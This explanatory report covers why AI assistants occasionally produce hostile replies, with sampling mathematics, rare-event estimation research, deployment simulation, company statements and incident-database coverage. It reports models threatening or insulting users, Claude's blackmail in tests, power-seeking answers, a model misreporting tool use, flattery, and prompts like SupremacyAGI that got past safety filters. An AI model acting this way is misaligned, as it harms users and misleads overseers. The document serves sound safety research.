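Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities:

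p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T). A token whose logit is d below the highest therefore has exp(−d/T) times the probability of the most likely token.

Suppose that an insulting word is 12 logits below the most likely token (an invented gap).

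| Temperature | Calculation | Probability relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | exp(−17.1) | about 4 in 100 million |
| 1 | exp(−12) | about 6 in a million |
| 1.3 | exp(−9.2) | about 1 in 10,000 |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 makes the insult about 2,700 times as likely relative to the top-ranked token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-ranked token (greedy decoding), so this insult never appears.

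Top-p sampling adds a cutoff. The software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps them until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. In the invented example from the discussion of Bing, the words "You are" led to "right" 70% of the time, "welcome" 29% and "wrong" 1%. With p set to 0.95, "wrong" can't come up, because the first two words add up to 99%.

That cutoff almost certainly excludes a word that is only 6 millionths as likely as the most likely token. If that token has a probability of 50%, the word's probability is about 3 in a million. The cutoff would keep the word only if tokens no likelier than it made up more than 5% of the total probability, which would take more than 16,000 of them.

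Under top-p sampling, then, an insult can normally appear only if the context has already made hostility more likely. Suppose a quarrel or a role-play prompt gives the leading token a probability of 60%, another token 30% and the insult 6%. The first two add up to only 90%, which is below the cutoff, so the insult can still be sampled. It is now 2.3 logits below the leading token instead of 12.

The opening words of a reply also become part of the context for the rest of it. Top-p limits how unlikely each word can be, but a series of permitted words can still be very unlikely. If four words in a row each have a probability of 3% and pass the top-p cutoff, the chance of getting all four is about 1 in 1.2 million (0.03⁴). Gemini's "This is for you, human" reply may have begun this way. Google didn't give the sampling settings in its statements about the reply, so outsiders can't calculate how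 likely that was.

### Why a rare reply can be fluent

The probability of a hostile reply is a product of two factors:

P(hostile reply) = P(hostile opening) × P(hostile continuation | hostile opening)

Only the first factor, the chance that a reply turns hostile, has to be tiny. The second, the chance that it then stays hostile, may be large, because after one insult another insult fits the text better than the answer to a quiz question. If each word of a 60-word threat were instead an independent accident with a 1% chance, the whole threat would have a probability of 1 in 10¹²⁰, and nobody would ever see one.

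In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this dependence to study rare harmful answers. They can have an altered, less safe version of a model write the first few tokens, then let the original model finish. This would be of little use if the original model usually turned away from the harmful answer those tokens began.

### Gibberish compared with a threat

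A fault in the sampling step itself produces gibberish rather than hostile replies. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving users nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, and it continued for hours, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). Gizmodo reports that OpenAI posted its first notice at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time and announced at 11:14 the next morning that it had solved the problem.

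OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the problem to an optimization that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. Inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips, gave incorrect results in certain configurations. As a result, the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" and produced words that made no sense together.

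The reply to Reddy shows none of these symptoms, although Google called it "non-sensical". It has several grammatical sentences that build on one another, which requires the software to keep choosing tokens that fit the text so far. The threat is therefore evidence that sampling was mostly working and that the model gave those words a reasonable probability once the reply had begun.

A technical fault could still have played a part. A brief error might corrupt one or two tokens at the start, after which a model working normally would continue fluently from the bad opening. Software could also send the model the wrong context, leading it to give a coherent answer to something the user never typed. Google didn't report either kind of fault. A fault that affects only one reply may leave no pattern to investigate, unlike the ChatGPT bug, which was easy to recognise because it affected many people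 within hours.

OpenAI could fix its bug without changing what the model had learned. But if a model assigns some probability to a fluent threat, its developer has to make the threat less likely through training, change the context, or block the text after the model generates it.

### One reply in a billion

Suppose that an assistant sends 2.5 billion replies a day and that one reply in a billion is hostile. Both numbers are illustrative. The first is in line with Angell and colleagues, who write that people query language models "billions of times every day" and cite a report on ChatGPT's daily prompts. The expected number of hostile replies in a year is:

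2.5 billion × 365 ÷ 1 billion ≈ 900

Someone who received 30 replies a day for ten years would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting a hostile one. Across all its users, the assistant would still insult or threaten two or three people every day.

If one hostile reply in a thousand becomes public, people who follow the news will see about one a year. The number would vary from year to year by chance, even if the assistant never changed. About 40% of years would have no public case, and about 23% would have two or more.

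Testing before release would almost certainly miss the problem. A test of a million replies would have a 0.1% chance of finding even one hostile reply, and a company would need to test about 3 billion for a 95% chance.

If an assistant gets a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days would have several and others none. The two figures are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues, who give this example, state the expected number correctly but treat the chance of at least one as roughly 1.

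The calculation is harder to run in reverse. Very different assistants could produce the same single headline a year:

| Hostile replies | Expected number per year | Share that surfaces | Public cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.9 | All | 0.9 |
| 1 in a billion | 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10 million | 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |

Readers therefore can't infer much about the per-reply rate from a public case without knowing how many such replies stay private. Google's phrase "an isolated incident" could apply to any row of the table.

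Smaller services also have enough traffic for rare outputs to appear regularly. If Tencent's Yuanbao sent ten replies a day to each of 50 million people, a rate of one hostile reply per billion would produce about one every two days. Tencent called the first insults a "low-probability anomaly", which is compatible with many other users having received insults too.

### Making rare behaviour common enough to measure

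Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs without generating billions of replies. They have mostly tested these methods on behaviour other than hostility, such as compliance with dangerous requests.

Angell and colleagues first measured how much testers can miss by checking only one answer per prompt. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

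| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. But Olmo's result implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. Unless the judge was much less reliable on the other models' answers, most of Llama's increase was real.

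Importance sampling, an older idea from statistics, can reduce the number of answers needed. Researchers deliberately make the rare event more common, then correct for the change. Suppose a certain word always triggers bad behaviour and appears in one prompt in a million. Testers can put it into half their prompts, 500,000 times as often, and count each bad result as 1/500,000 of a result.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. Wu and Hilton picked target tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random prompts. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion prompts, then allowed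 each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. In its more successful version, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, split each record into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts. The 65,536 records gave about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the researchers calculated how many would lead to the target token. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that a company could easily filter out a single unwanted token. The harder problem is behaviour that takes many tokens, such as a threat.

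Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole answers. They steered a model's activations so that it complied more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the steered model. An answer that was 100 times as likely to come from the steered model counted as 1/100 of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no example about 95% of the time.

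They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This makes it more plausible that an added space affected Gemini's replies, as one X user claimed, but doesn't confirm it. Testing only one wording could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk in similar conversations. Google could use the method on Reddy's conversation, but outsiders could not, because it requires access to a model's activations and probabilities.

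Another strategy divides a very rare event into more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event is as likely as six one-in-ten events in a row. Testers can start with many prompts, keep the tenth that come closest to the behaviour, vary those, and repeat. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, did this with the activations of small models. In their tests, their own method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when missing a danger was the worse error.

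*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of rare outputs from a model's replies alone. Eshra and colleagues applied a step-by-step search to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. The same method could be used with a measure of hostility instead of length. But it builds artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how common a behaviour is in real use. They also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so would miss a threat that appears only when tokens are sampled at random.

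### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Importance sampling and step-by-step searches estimate a probability under the conditions that researchers choose. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead try to predict what will happen when the number of prompts grows. They start with the elicitation probability, the share of answers to one prompt that show a given behaviour. If prompt i has elicitation probability p_i, and each of n prompts gets one answer, then:

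P(at least one bad answer) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one hostile reply across many conversations can be high because a few prompts are dangerous or because a great many are very slightly so. The reply to Reddy could reflect either a tiny risk in every conversation or a larger risk in a few.

To forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set of prompts, the researchers measure a smaller set and extend the trend in its ten highest probabilities. They assume that the logarithm of the top probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. In an invented example, the top probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its earlier value, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 470, for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60, for 100,000.

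Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts that asked Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

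The method also worked in a test with ordinary assistant roles. The researchers had Claude write system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how often Claude chose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under those prompts. This test is closer to an unprovoked reply. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase, and reaching a billion replies would require another large increase. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and a new viral prompt like the one about SupremacyAGI would not.

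### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its test prompts more realistic. In June 2026 it described a method called deployment simulation, in which it removes the old model's last answer from a recent ChatGPT conversation and has an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new answers for misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic and compares the results.

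In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested simulated deployment on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about the use of tools, using about 1.3 million conversations. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. A test built from prompts that had caused trouble before was right in 7. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

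The predictions for GPT-5.4 as a whole were only about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The largest error came from a behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real service.

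The method would suit a case like Reddy's well in one respect, because it replays homework and other routine requests that people looking for dangerous answers might not think to test. But OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the rarest behaviour the method can measure occurs in about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion replies a day, that would be 12,500 times daily. For anything rarer, OpenAI still relies on testers who deliberately provoke a model, and such tests are better at finding provoked replies than unprovoked ones.

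Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, which would amount to importance sampling on real traffic. To do this for hostile replies, a company would first have to know which conversations are risky. Judging from the public cases, these may include conversations with repeated corrections or broken promises, but a company probably would not have classed Reddy's homework conversation as risky.

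### From a reply to a headline

After release, the public learns of a hostile reply only if someone notices it, saves it and posts it, and enough other people share the post for journalists to report it. As an invented example, if users notice half of all hostile replies, save a fifth of those and post a fifth of what they save, and one post in 20 reaches the news, then one hostile reply in a thousand reaches the news. If twice as many people posted the replies they saved, the number of public cases would double even if the assistant had not changed, which complicates any comparison between years.

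A hostile reply can go unnoticed if nobody reads it. Gemini's long despairing log came from a session that its user had left running, and a user could easily miss a single rude line in the middle of such a log. A filter can also remove a reply before anyone saves it. Seth Lazar kept Bing's threats only because he was recording his screen. People who expect an outburst are more likely to be ready to record one, so deliberate tests are probably overrepresented among the saved cases.

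People are more likely to post a hostile reply if they are comfortable showing the conversation. Someone who asked about an illness or a debt may prefer to keep it private. Reddy's sister was beside him, and she shared the link. A person who was alone and already in distress might close the window, so the most harmful replies may be among the least likely to be made public.

Users may also have their own behaviour to hide. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, November 2026) reported a claim that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted their chatbots. The share of messages containing an insult must be much smaller, because that figure counts everyone who has ever done so. But even a small share could account for most hostile replies. To use invented numbers, if 0.3% of messages were insulting and these were 1,000 times as likely as other messages to draw a hostile reply, they would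 account for about three-quarters of all hostile replies. Anyone who posts one of these replies has a reason to crop out the insult above it, so screenshots probably make hostility look less provoked than it is.

The replies that spread are short, shocking or funny, like the KFC threat. They spread more easily if someone famous shares them, as Elon Musk did with Claude's one-word "Yes". A contemptuous remark in the middle of a long answer about tax would be just as hostile by definition, but few people would repost it.

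Dozens of articles can describe one reply, as they did with Reddy's, so counting articles can overstate the number of events. Coverage also encourages imitation. After the first screenshots of the emoji request and SupremacyAGI, other people tried the same prompts and posted their results. Those posts show that the prompts worked, but not that Copilot had become more hostile to people who hadn't used them. Forged screenshots can inflate the number further, so the count of publicly reported replies isn't always too low.

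A company could avoid these biases by scanning all its replies with an automatic classifier, but the rarity of hostile replies makes this difficult too. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000, an assistant sending 2.5 billion replies a day would produce 25,000 false alarms a day, or 10,000 for every real hostile reply. The company would need a second, stricter check to filter the flagged replies before staff read the rest.

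Outside researchers can't do even this, because companies usually can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations from a collection called WildChat, and their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The substitute is useful for fairly common misbehaviour, but 100,000 conversations would have only about a 0.01% chance of producing a single example of a reply that occurs once in a billion conversations.

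## How companies and incident databases classified the replies

Microsoft, Google, Tencent and OpenAI used different words for their assistants' replies, including "exploit" and "low-probability anomaly". The table lists those words with the circumstances of each case. It includes Gemini's coding outbursts and ChatGPT's lines for quarrelling drivers, which weren't aimed at the user, because the companies explained them in similar terms.

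| Case and date | What set it off | Provoked? | Authentication | Company's label | Announced fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | A leading question, talk of a hidden self, a correction about a film | Mixed | Good for von Hagen and Roose, weaker for the film quarrel | Long sessions and mirrored tone | Limits on chat length |
| Copilot and emojis, February 2024 | A request to leave out emojis | No | Fair: a reporter got similar threats | Prompts crafted to bypass safety systems | Stronger filters |
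| Copilot and Fraser, February 2024 | The same request, a Joker premise, a question about ending his life | Partly | Good: he published the whole chat | The same | The same |
| Copilot as SupremacyAGI, February 2024 | A complaint about having to worship it | Yes | Good: many users got similar replies | Exploit | Unspecified precautions |
| Gemini and Reddy, November 2024 | Two quiz questions | No | Very good: a log on Google's site | Non-sensical, policy violation, isolated incident | Action against similar outputs |
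| Gemini's coding outbursts, June to August 2025 | Repeated failures to fix code | No | Good: Google acknowledged them | Infinite looping bug | Updates |
| Yuanbao and code, January 2026 | Requests for changes | No | Very good: a recording and Tencent's log check | Low-probability anomaly | Review and optimisation |
| Yuanbao's greeting, February 2026 | Repeated changes to an image | Mostly not | Good: Tencent confirmed it | Abnormal output over several turns | A correction, without details |
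| Claude's "yes", March 2026 | Leading questions | Yes | Weak: screenshots only | None known | None known |
| ChatGPT in parking disputes, published 2026 | Instructions to reply for angry people | Yes, by role-play | Very good: an experiment OpenAI didn't dispute | Retired model | Newer models, work on long chats |
| Gemini and KFC, November 2026 | One question asked over and over | Apparently not | Weak: screenshots only | None known | None known |

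### Exploits and policy violations

Microsoft used the word "exploit" to explain the SupremacyAGI replies, which implies that Copilot worked properly until a user's message got around its protections. On that account, the user is mostly responsible and Microsoft only has to fix the weakness. To justify the word, Microsoft would need to name the protection that the prompt defeated and show that Copilot stayed polite when people asked the same thing without the trick. The prompt did contain a trick, since it treated a false name and a false law as real, but Microsoft never named a protection. Its similar claim about the emoji request is weaker because that request contained no trick.

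*Claude Doesn't Want to Die*, written by a recipient of the SupremacyAGI threats, says that Copilot "threatened to kill me", although the message it quotes threatens capture and painful experiments.

Google uses a different definition in the rules of a programme that pays researchers for finding security flaws in its AI. The Ukrainian site Highload's *В Google не вважають проблемою, що Gemini іноді бреше користувачам*, following a report in The Register, quotes a rule that excludes violating, misleading or false content within a session, including standard jailbreaks. Google wants people to send such cases as ordinary product feedback. By that rule, the SupremacyAGI prompt would probably not count as a security flaw, so readers can't rely on "exploit" as a settled technical category.

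Google said that the reply to Reddy had violated its policies. This is one of the least informative labels, because it compares the text with a rule without explaining the cause. It is also the best supported, since anyone can check it by reading the reply beside the published guidelines. The label places responsibility with Google, because a company's assistant should follow the company's rules whatever the user types.

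### Nonsense and isolated incidents

In the same statement, Google called the reply "non-sensical" and an example of what language models sometimes produce. By that explanation, the cause is the technology in general, and Google is no more responsible than any other developer of such models. Search Engine World's *Google Gemini Freaks Out and Goes Full On Sky Net* mocked the statement as a canned response from a company that couldn't be bothered on a weekend.

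The label would suit text like the gibberish ChatGPT produced in February 2024. Google could have supported the label by regenerating the answer to Reddy's last message and showing that the results were incoherent. The label also fits badly with Google's claim that the reply violated its policies, since a rule against encouraging self-harm applies only because the reply's meaning is clear.

In later statements to Information Age and Tom's Guide, Google called the reply an "isolated incident", which is a claim about frequency. If the claim is true, Google had little to fix, and other users were unlikely to receive a similar reply. Only Google could support it, by searching other replies for similar text and publishing how many it had searched.

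The value of that search as evidence depends heavily on its size. If Google had checked 10 million other replies and found no similar ones, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10 million, because at that rate a search of this size would find none 5% of the time. An assistant sending 2.5 billion replies a day, the illustrative figure used earlier, would then write about 750 such replies daily.

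### Bugs, anomalies and retired models

Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind called Gemini's coding outbursts an "infinite looping" bug and joked that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day", according to NDTV's *Google AI Chatbot Gemini Has A Meltdown After Failing Task* (2025). A company that reports a bug accepts responsibility, but for an ordinary mistake that engineers will soon fix. "Infinite looping" only describes a symptom. To justify calling it a bug, Google would have had to identify the faulty part and show that repairing it stopped the outbursts.

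Tencent called the insults an "anomaly", which is closer to Google's "isolated incident" than to calling them a bug, because it describes how rare they were, not what caused them. In the translation by EyeShenzhen (2026), the company added that AI models "may occasionally generate unexpected and flawed replies", much as Google had said of language models. But Tencent also said, more plainly than any other company, that the user had done nothing wrong.

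Tencent could have supported its "low-probability" claim by calculating the probability its model had given the insults, or by counting similar insults in its logs. The claim is open to some doubt because TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) attributes the screenshots and recordings to multiple users, although The Star describes only Jianghan's. If several people had received such replies within days, the replies were rare only relative to Yuanbao's enormous traffic.

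Tencent had promised targeted work on the model in January, and TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that it promised improvement again after the insult in February's New Year greeting. The second insult casts doubt on the first fix, but it appeared inside an image, and a repair to Yuanbao's coding answers might have worked without affecting its images.

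OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that GPT-4o was no longer available, which attributed the behaviour in the Lancaster experiment to one version and treated responsibility for it as a past matter. Retiring a model ends the risk from that model, while a company can't promise that a filter will do the same. But OpenAI's statement also suggests that the successors behave better, which only a repeat of the experiment could show.

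### What a technical account can contain

None of these companies appears to have published a technical account of a hostile reply. Microsoft came closest with its explanation of Bing's long sessions, but it released no data.

OpenAI needed only a few sentences in its notice about the ChatGPT gibberish to name a fault and let readers see how it would cause those symptoms. A hostile reply is harder to explain this way because there may be no fault to name.

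Companies can still investigate learned behaviour. Fortune reported that Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail in tests on stories about evil AI, and that it retrained the model on fiction about AI behaving admirably and taught it why some actions suited its purpose better than others. Claude did not use blackmail in later tests. This is better evidence that the retraining worked than that Anthropic had found the cause, because admirable stories might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it.

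For comparison, OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company restored an earlier version within days and promised to disclose more of its models' known limitations, include ChatGPT users in tests and strengthen its review before release. If the flattery stopped when the old version returned, the update very probably caused it. Outsiders can also check whether OpenAI kept its promises, but they can't check "action to prevent similar outputs".

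### The same events in two databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection with human editors. Its entry on Reddy, *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query*, describes his request as ordinary, links to the full conversation, and says that the output violated Google's safety guidelines. An automatic classifier filed the event under exposure to toxic content and labeled it as unintentional harm caused by AI.

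Other parts of the entry are less reliable. It lists Gemini, a product rather than a separate organisation, as the deployer of Google's system. Its automatic list of similar incidents would be little help to someone looking for earlier hostile replies. The list starts with a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping centre and another that ended up in a fountain. Only the third suggestion, Microsoft's Tay, is a chatbot.

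The database's entry on Gemini's coding outbursts is worded more carefully. Its title describes them as "Attributed to Bug", which presents the bug as someone's explanation rather than an established cause. One of the entry's three press reports, from NDTV, wrongly describes the reply to Reddy as an earlier case of Gemini "roasting itself" after failing at a task. Gemini had insulted Reddy, and it had been answering his questions without trouble.

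The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news coverage automatically. The monitor is still in beta, and a model writes its summaries. It classifies an event as an incident if harm has occurred and as a hazard if harm is only plausible.

The summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* gives "prompt injection techniques that bypassed safety filters" as the cause of Copilot's replies to users in distress. This is close to Microsoft's account, which Fraser disputed, but the summary presents it as fact. The term "prompt injection" probably came from Bloomberg's article. Further down, the entry explains why the case counts as an incident and notes, as the summary does not, that at least one user reported harmful replies "without such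 manipulation".

The OECD entry on SupremacyAGI goes further than Microsoft did. It says someone "maliciously manipulated" Copilot, though many of the people who pasted in the prompt were probably just curious. It also claims psychological harm on the basis that users received threatening messages, but doesn't identify anyone who was distressed.

The monitor doesn't apply that standard consistently. It treated reading Copilot's threat as a harm, but its entry on Claude's "yes" lists no actual harm, even though Miller had received a message saying that Claude would kill her. The OECD describes the danger as what might follow if Claude acted on such reasoning. One could defend the difference by pointing out that Claude was answering a hypothetical question, but that isn't the reason the OECD gives.

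Two other OECD entries are easier to accept. *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* classes the Lancaster experiment as a hazard, since nobody in it was the target of ChatGPT's replies. *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026) treats the New Year insult as a harm that had already happened and says it violated the user's personality rights, which protect dignity and reputation under Chinese civil law. The entry also repeats Tencent's explanation, but says only that the incident was "attributed" to it.

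### Incidents and securities filings

Both databases rely on news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same events in companies' own documents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements.

The researchers combined these two databases with a third and grouped duplicate records, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned each incident, and each passage about an AI risk in the filings, to one of 24 risk types, such as privacy or toxic content. On a sample of 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then checked whether a company had named an incident's risk type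 before the incident happened, and whether the company named it in its next filing.

This was possible for 1,901 incidents.

| Risk type in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Named only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Named only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never named | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings. This count excludes Google's admission to journalists that Gemini had written the reply to Reddy. A company that left a type of risk out of its filings did not necessarily break the law, because a harm can be serious for a person but unimportant to investors.

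The one-half figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. The share of incidents in which companies never named the risk fell to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% when any mention of AI harm in a filing counted. For toxic content, the share was between 55% and 64%, slightly above average.

Gemini's reply to Reddy is one of the successes by this measure. The appendix codes it as toxic content, with psychological harm to an individual. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned in its annual report of January 2024 that its AI work might bring risks related to "harmful content". In its next filing, in February 2025, Alphabet added violations of the right of publicity, which concerns the use of a person's name or likeness, to its list of AI risks, but changed nothing about harmful content. The researchers call such a revision unspecific.

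An investor reading either report would have learned that Gemini might produce something harmful, but not that it had told a student to die. This is typical of the large companies. The researchers checked a sample of incidents whose risk type a company had named throughout. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents matched a passage about the same kind of system or use. In the same sample, a case of Bing giving false answers in long conversations matched a sentence general enough to cover almost anything, "AI algorithms may be flawed", in a Microsoft filing from January 2023.

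Snap's filings suggest that regulators can prompt companies to disclose more detail about AI harms. In August 2023 its chatbot, My AI, mistakenly posted an unintelligible image to users' feeds. Snap's filing at the time named no AI harm, but its report that October warned of harmful and misleading outputs. The same passage mentions a preliminary enforcement notice from the UK's data protection regulator, so the new warning may have had more to do with the regulator than with the image. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly argue that companies disclose a harm once somebody can penalize them for it.

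The study can't cover several of the assistants in the table because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies without such filings. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Would a company have to report a threat?

US securities law probably wouldn't require a company to report a single hostile reply. The standard for disclosure is whether the information matters to investors in the company as a whole, and a reply that upset one student is unlikely to affect Alphabet's value.

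The EU's AI Act comes closer. It defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The reply to Reddy would be hard to fit into this list. It frightened him and he slept badly for some days, which is a real harm but probably not serious harm to his health in the legal sense. The third outcome requires a breach of a specific legal obligation, and an insult from a chatbot isn't obviously such a breach.

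The Act also limits who must report. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for marking exams or selecting job applicants, must report serious incidents under rules that the EU is still phasing in. A general assistant that answers quiz questions normally isn't classed as high-risk. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which could include Google or OpenAI, have a separate duty that also covers only serious incidents. Neither duty was in force in November 2024.

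A company would have a much stronger reason to report if someone came to serious harm after reading such a reply, because the definition includes indirect causes. But the company would first have to learn of the connection, which could be difficult if the person had been alone and told nobody about the chat. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public, so other users might never hear of the harm even if the company reported it.

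## Did hostile replies become rarer after 2023?

An assistant can become less likely to insult people and still send as many insults as before if it also writes more replies. The rate per reply, the total number of hostile replies and the number that go viral can therefore move in different directions. The table shows a hypothetical assistant whose rate falls tenfold while its traffic grows tenfold.

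| | Earlier year | Later year, if people have lost interest | Later year, if people are on the lookout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies sent | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Hostile replies per billion | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile replies in total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that go viral | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Viral cases | 5 | 1 | 20 |

The assistant sends 1,000 hostile replies in both versions of the later year, the same number as before. Someone who followed only the news would think hostile replies had fallen by 80% in one version and quadrupled in the other.

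When traffic grows tenfold but the number of hostile replies stays the same, each user's risk over the year falls to a tenth if the growth comes from new users, but doesn't change if the same people are using the assistant ten times as much.

### Counting cases by year

No incident database appears to publish a yearly count of hostile replies. A hand count of the best-known cases gives different trends under different counting rules.

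| Counting rule | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation or shared prompt separately | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One per assistant per month | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| One per assistant per month, without unconfirmed screenshots | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The four cases from 2023 are Bing's exchanges with von Hagen, Roose, Lazar and the user who asked about the Avatar film. The 2024 cases are the emoji request, Fraser's conversation, SupremacyAGI and Gemini's reply to Reddy. The 2026 cases are Yuanbao's two outbursts, Claude's "yes" and the KFC threat. Gemini's coding outbursts in 2025 don't count because Gemini insulted only itself.

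Under the first rule, the number of cases changed little apart from a drop to zero in 2025, but under the second it grew. Counts this small also vary a lot by chance. If a year has four cases, the expected number could plausibly have been anywhere from about one to ten. The zero means only that no case from 2025 became as well known as the others.

Incident databases hold far more events, but they don't separate out hostile replies. Allmendinger and colleagues coded Gemini's reply to Reddy as toxic content, a category that also covers hateful material about third parties. Their figures imply that incidents involving listed companies rose from about 50 a quarter in 2021 to about 95 a quarter in the first half of 2026. These counts include car crashes and scam advertisements, and companies were using much more AI by the end of the period.

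Some incidents may also be assigned to the wrong year. Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents and dated the rest by when a database listed them. They also warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Hostile replies from assistants such as Yuanbao therefore probably go unrecorded more often.

Entries vary even more in how much they cover. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study of nearly 700 cases, and OECD's *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* combines a man's death with wrong answers in Google's search summaries. Each would count as one in a yearly total, as would Gemini's reply to Reddy.

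### What a system card measures

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all safety evaluations. The main test uses conversations representative of difficult real-world use and measures how often the model's answers comply with OpenAI's policies.

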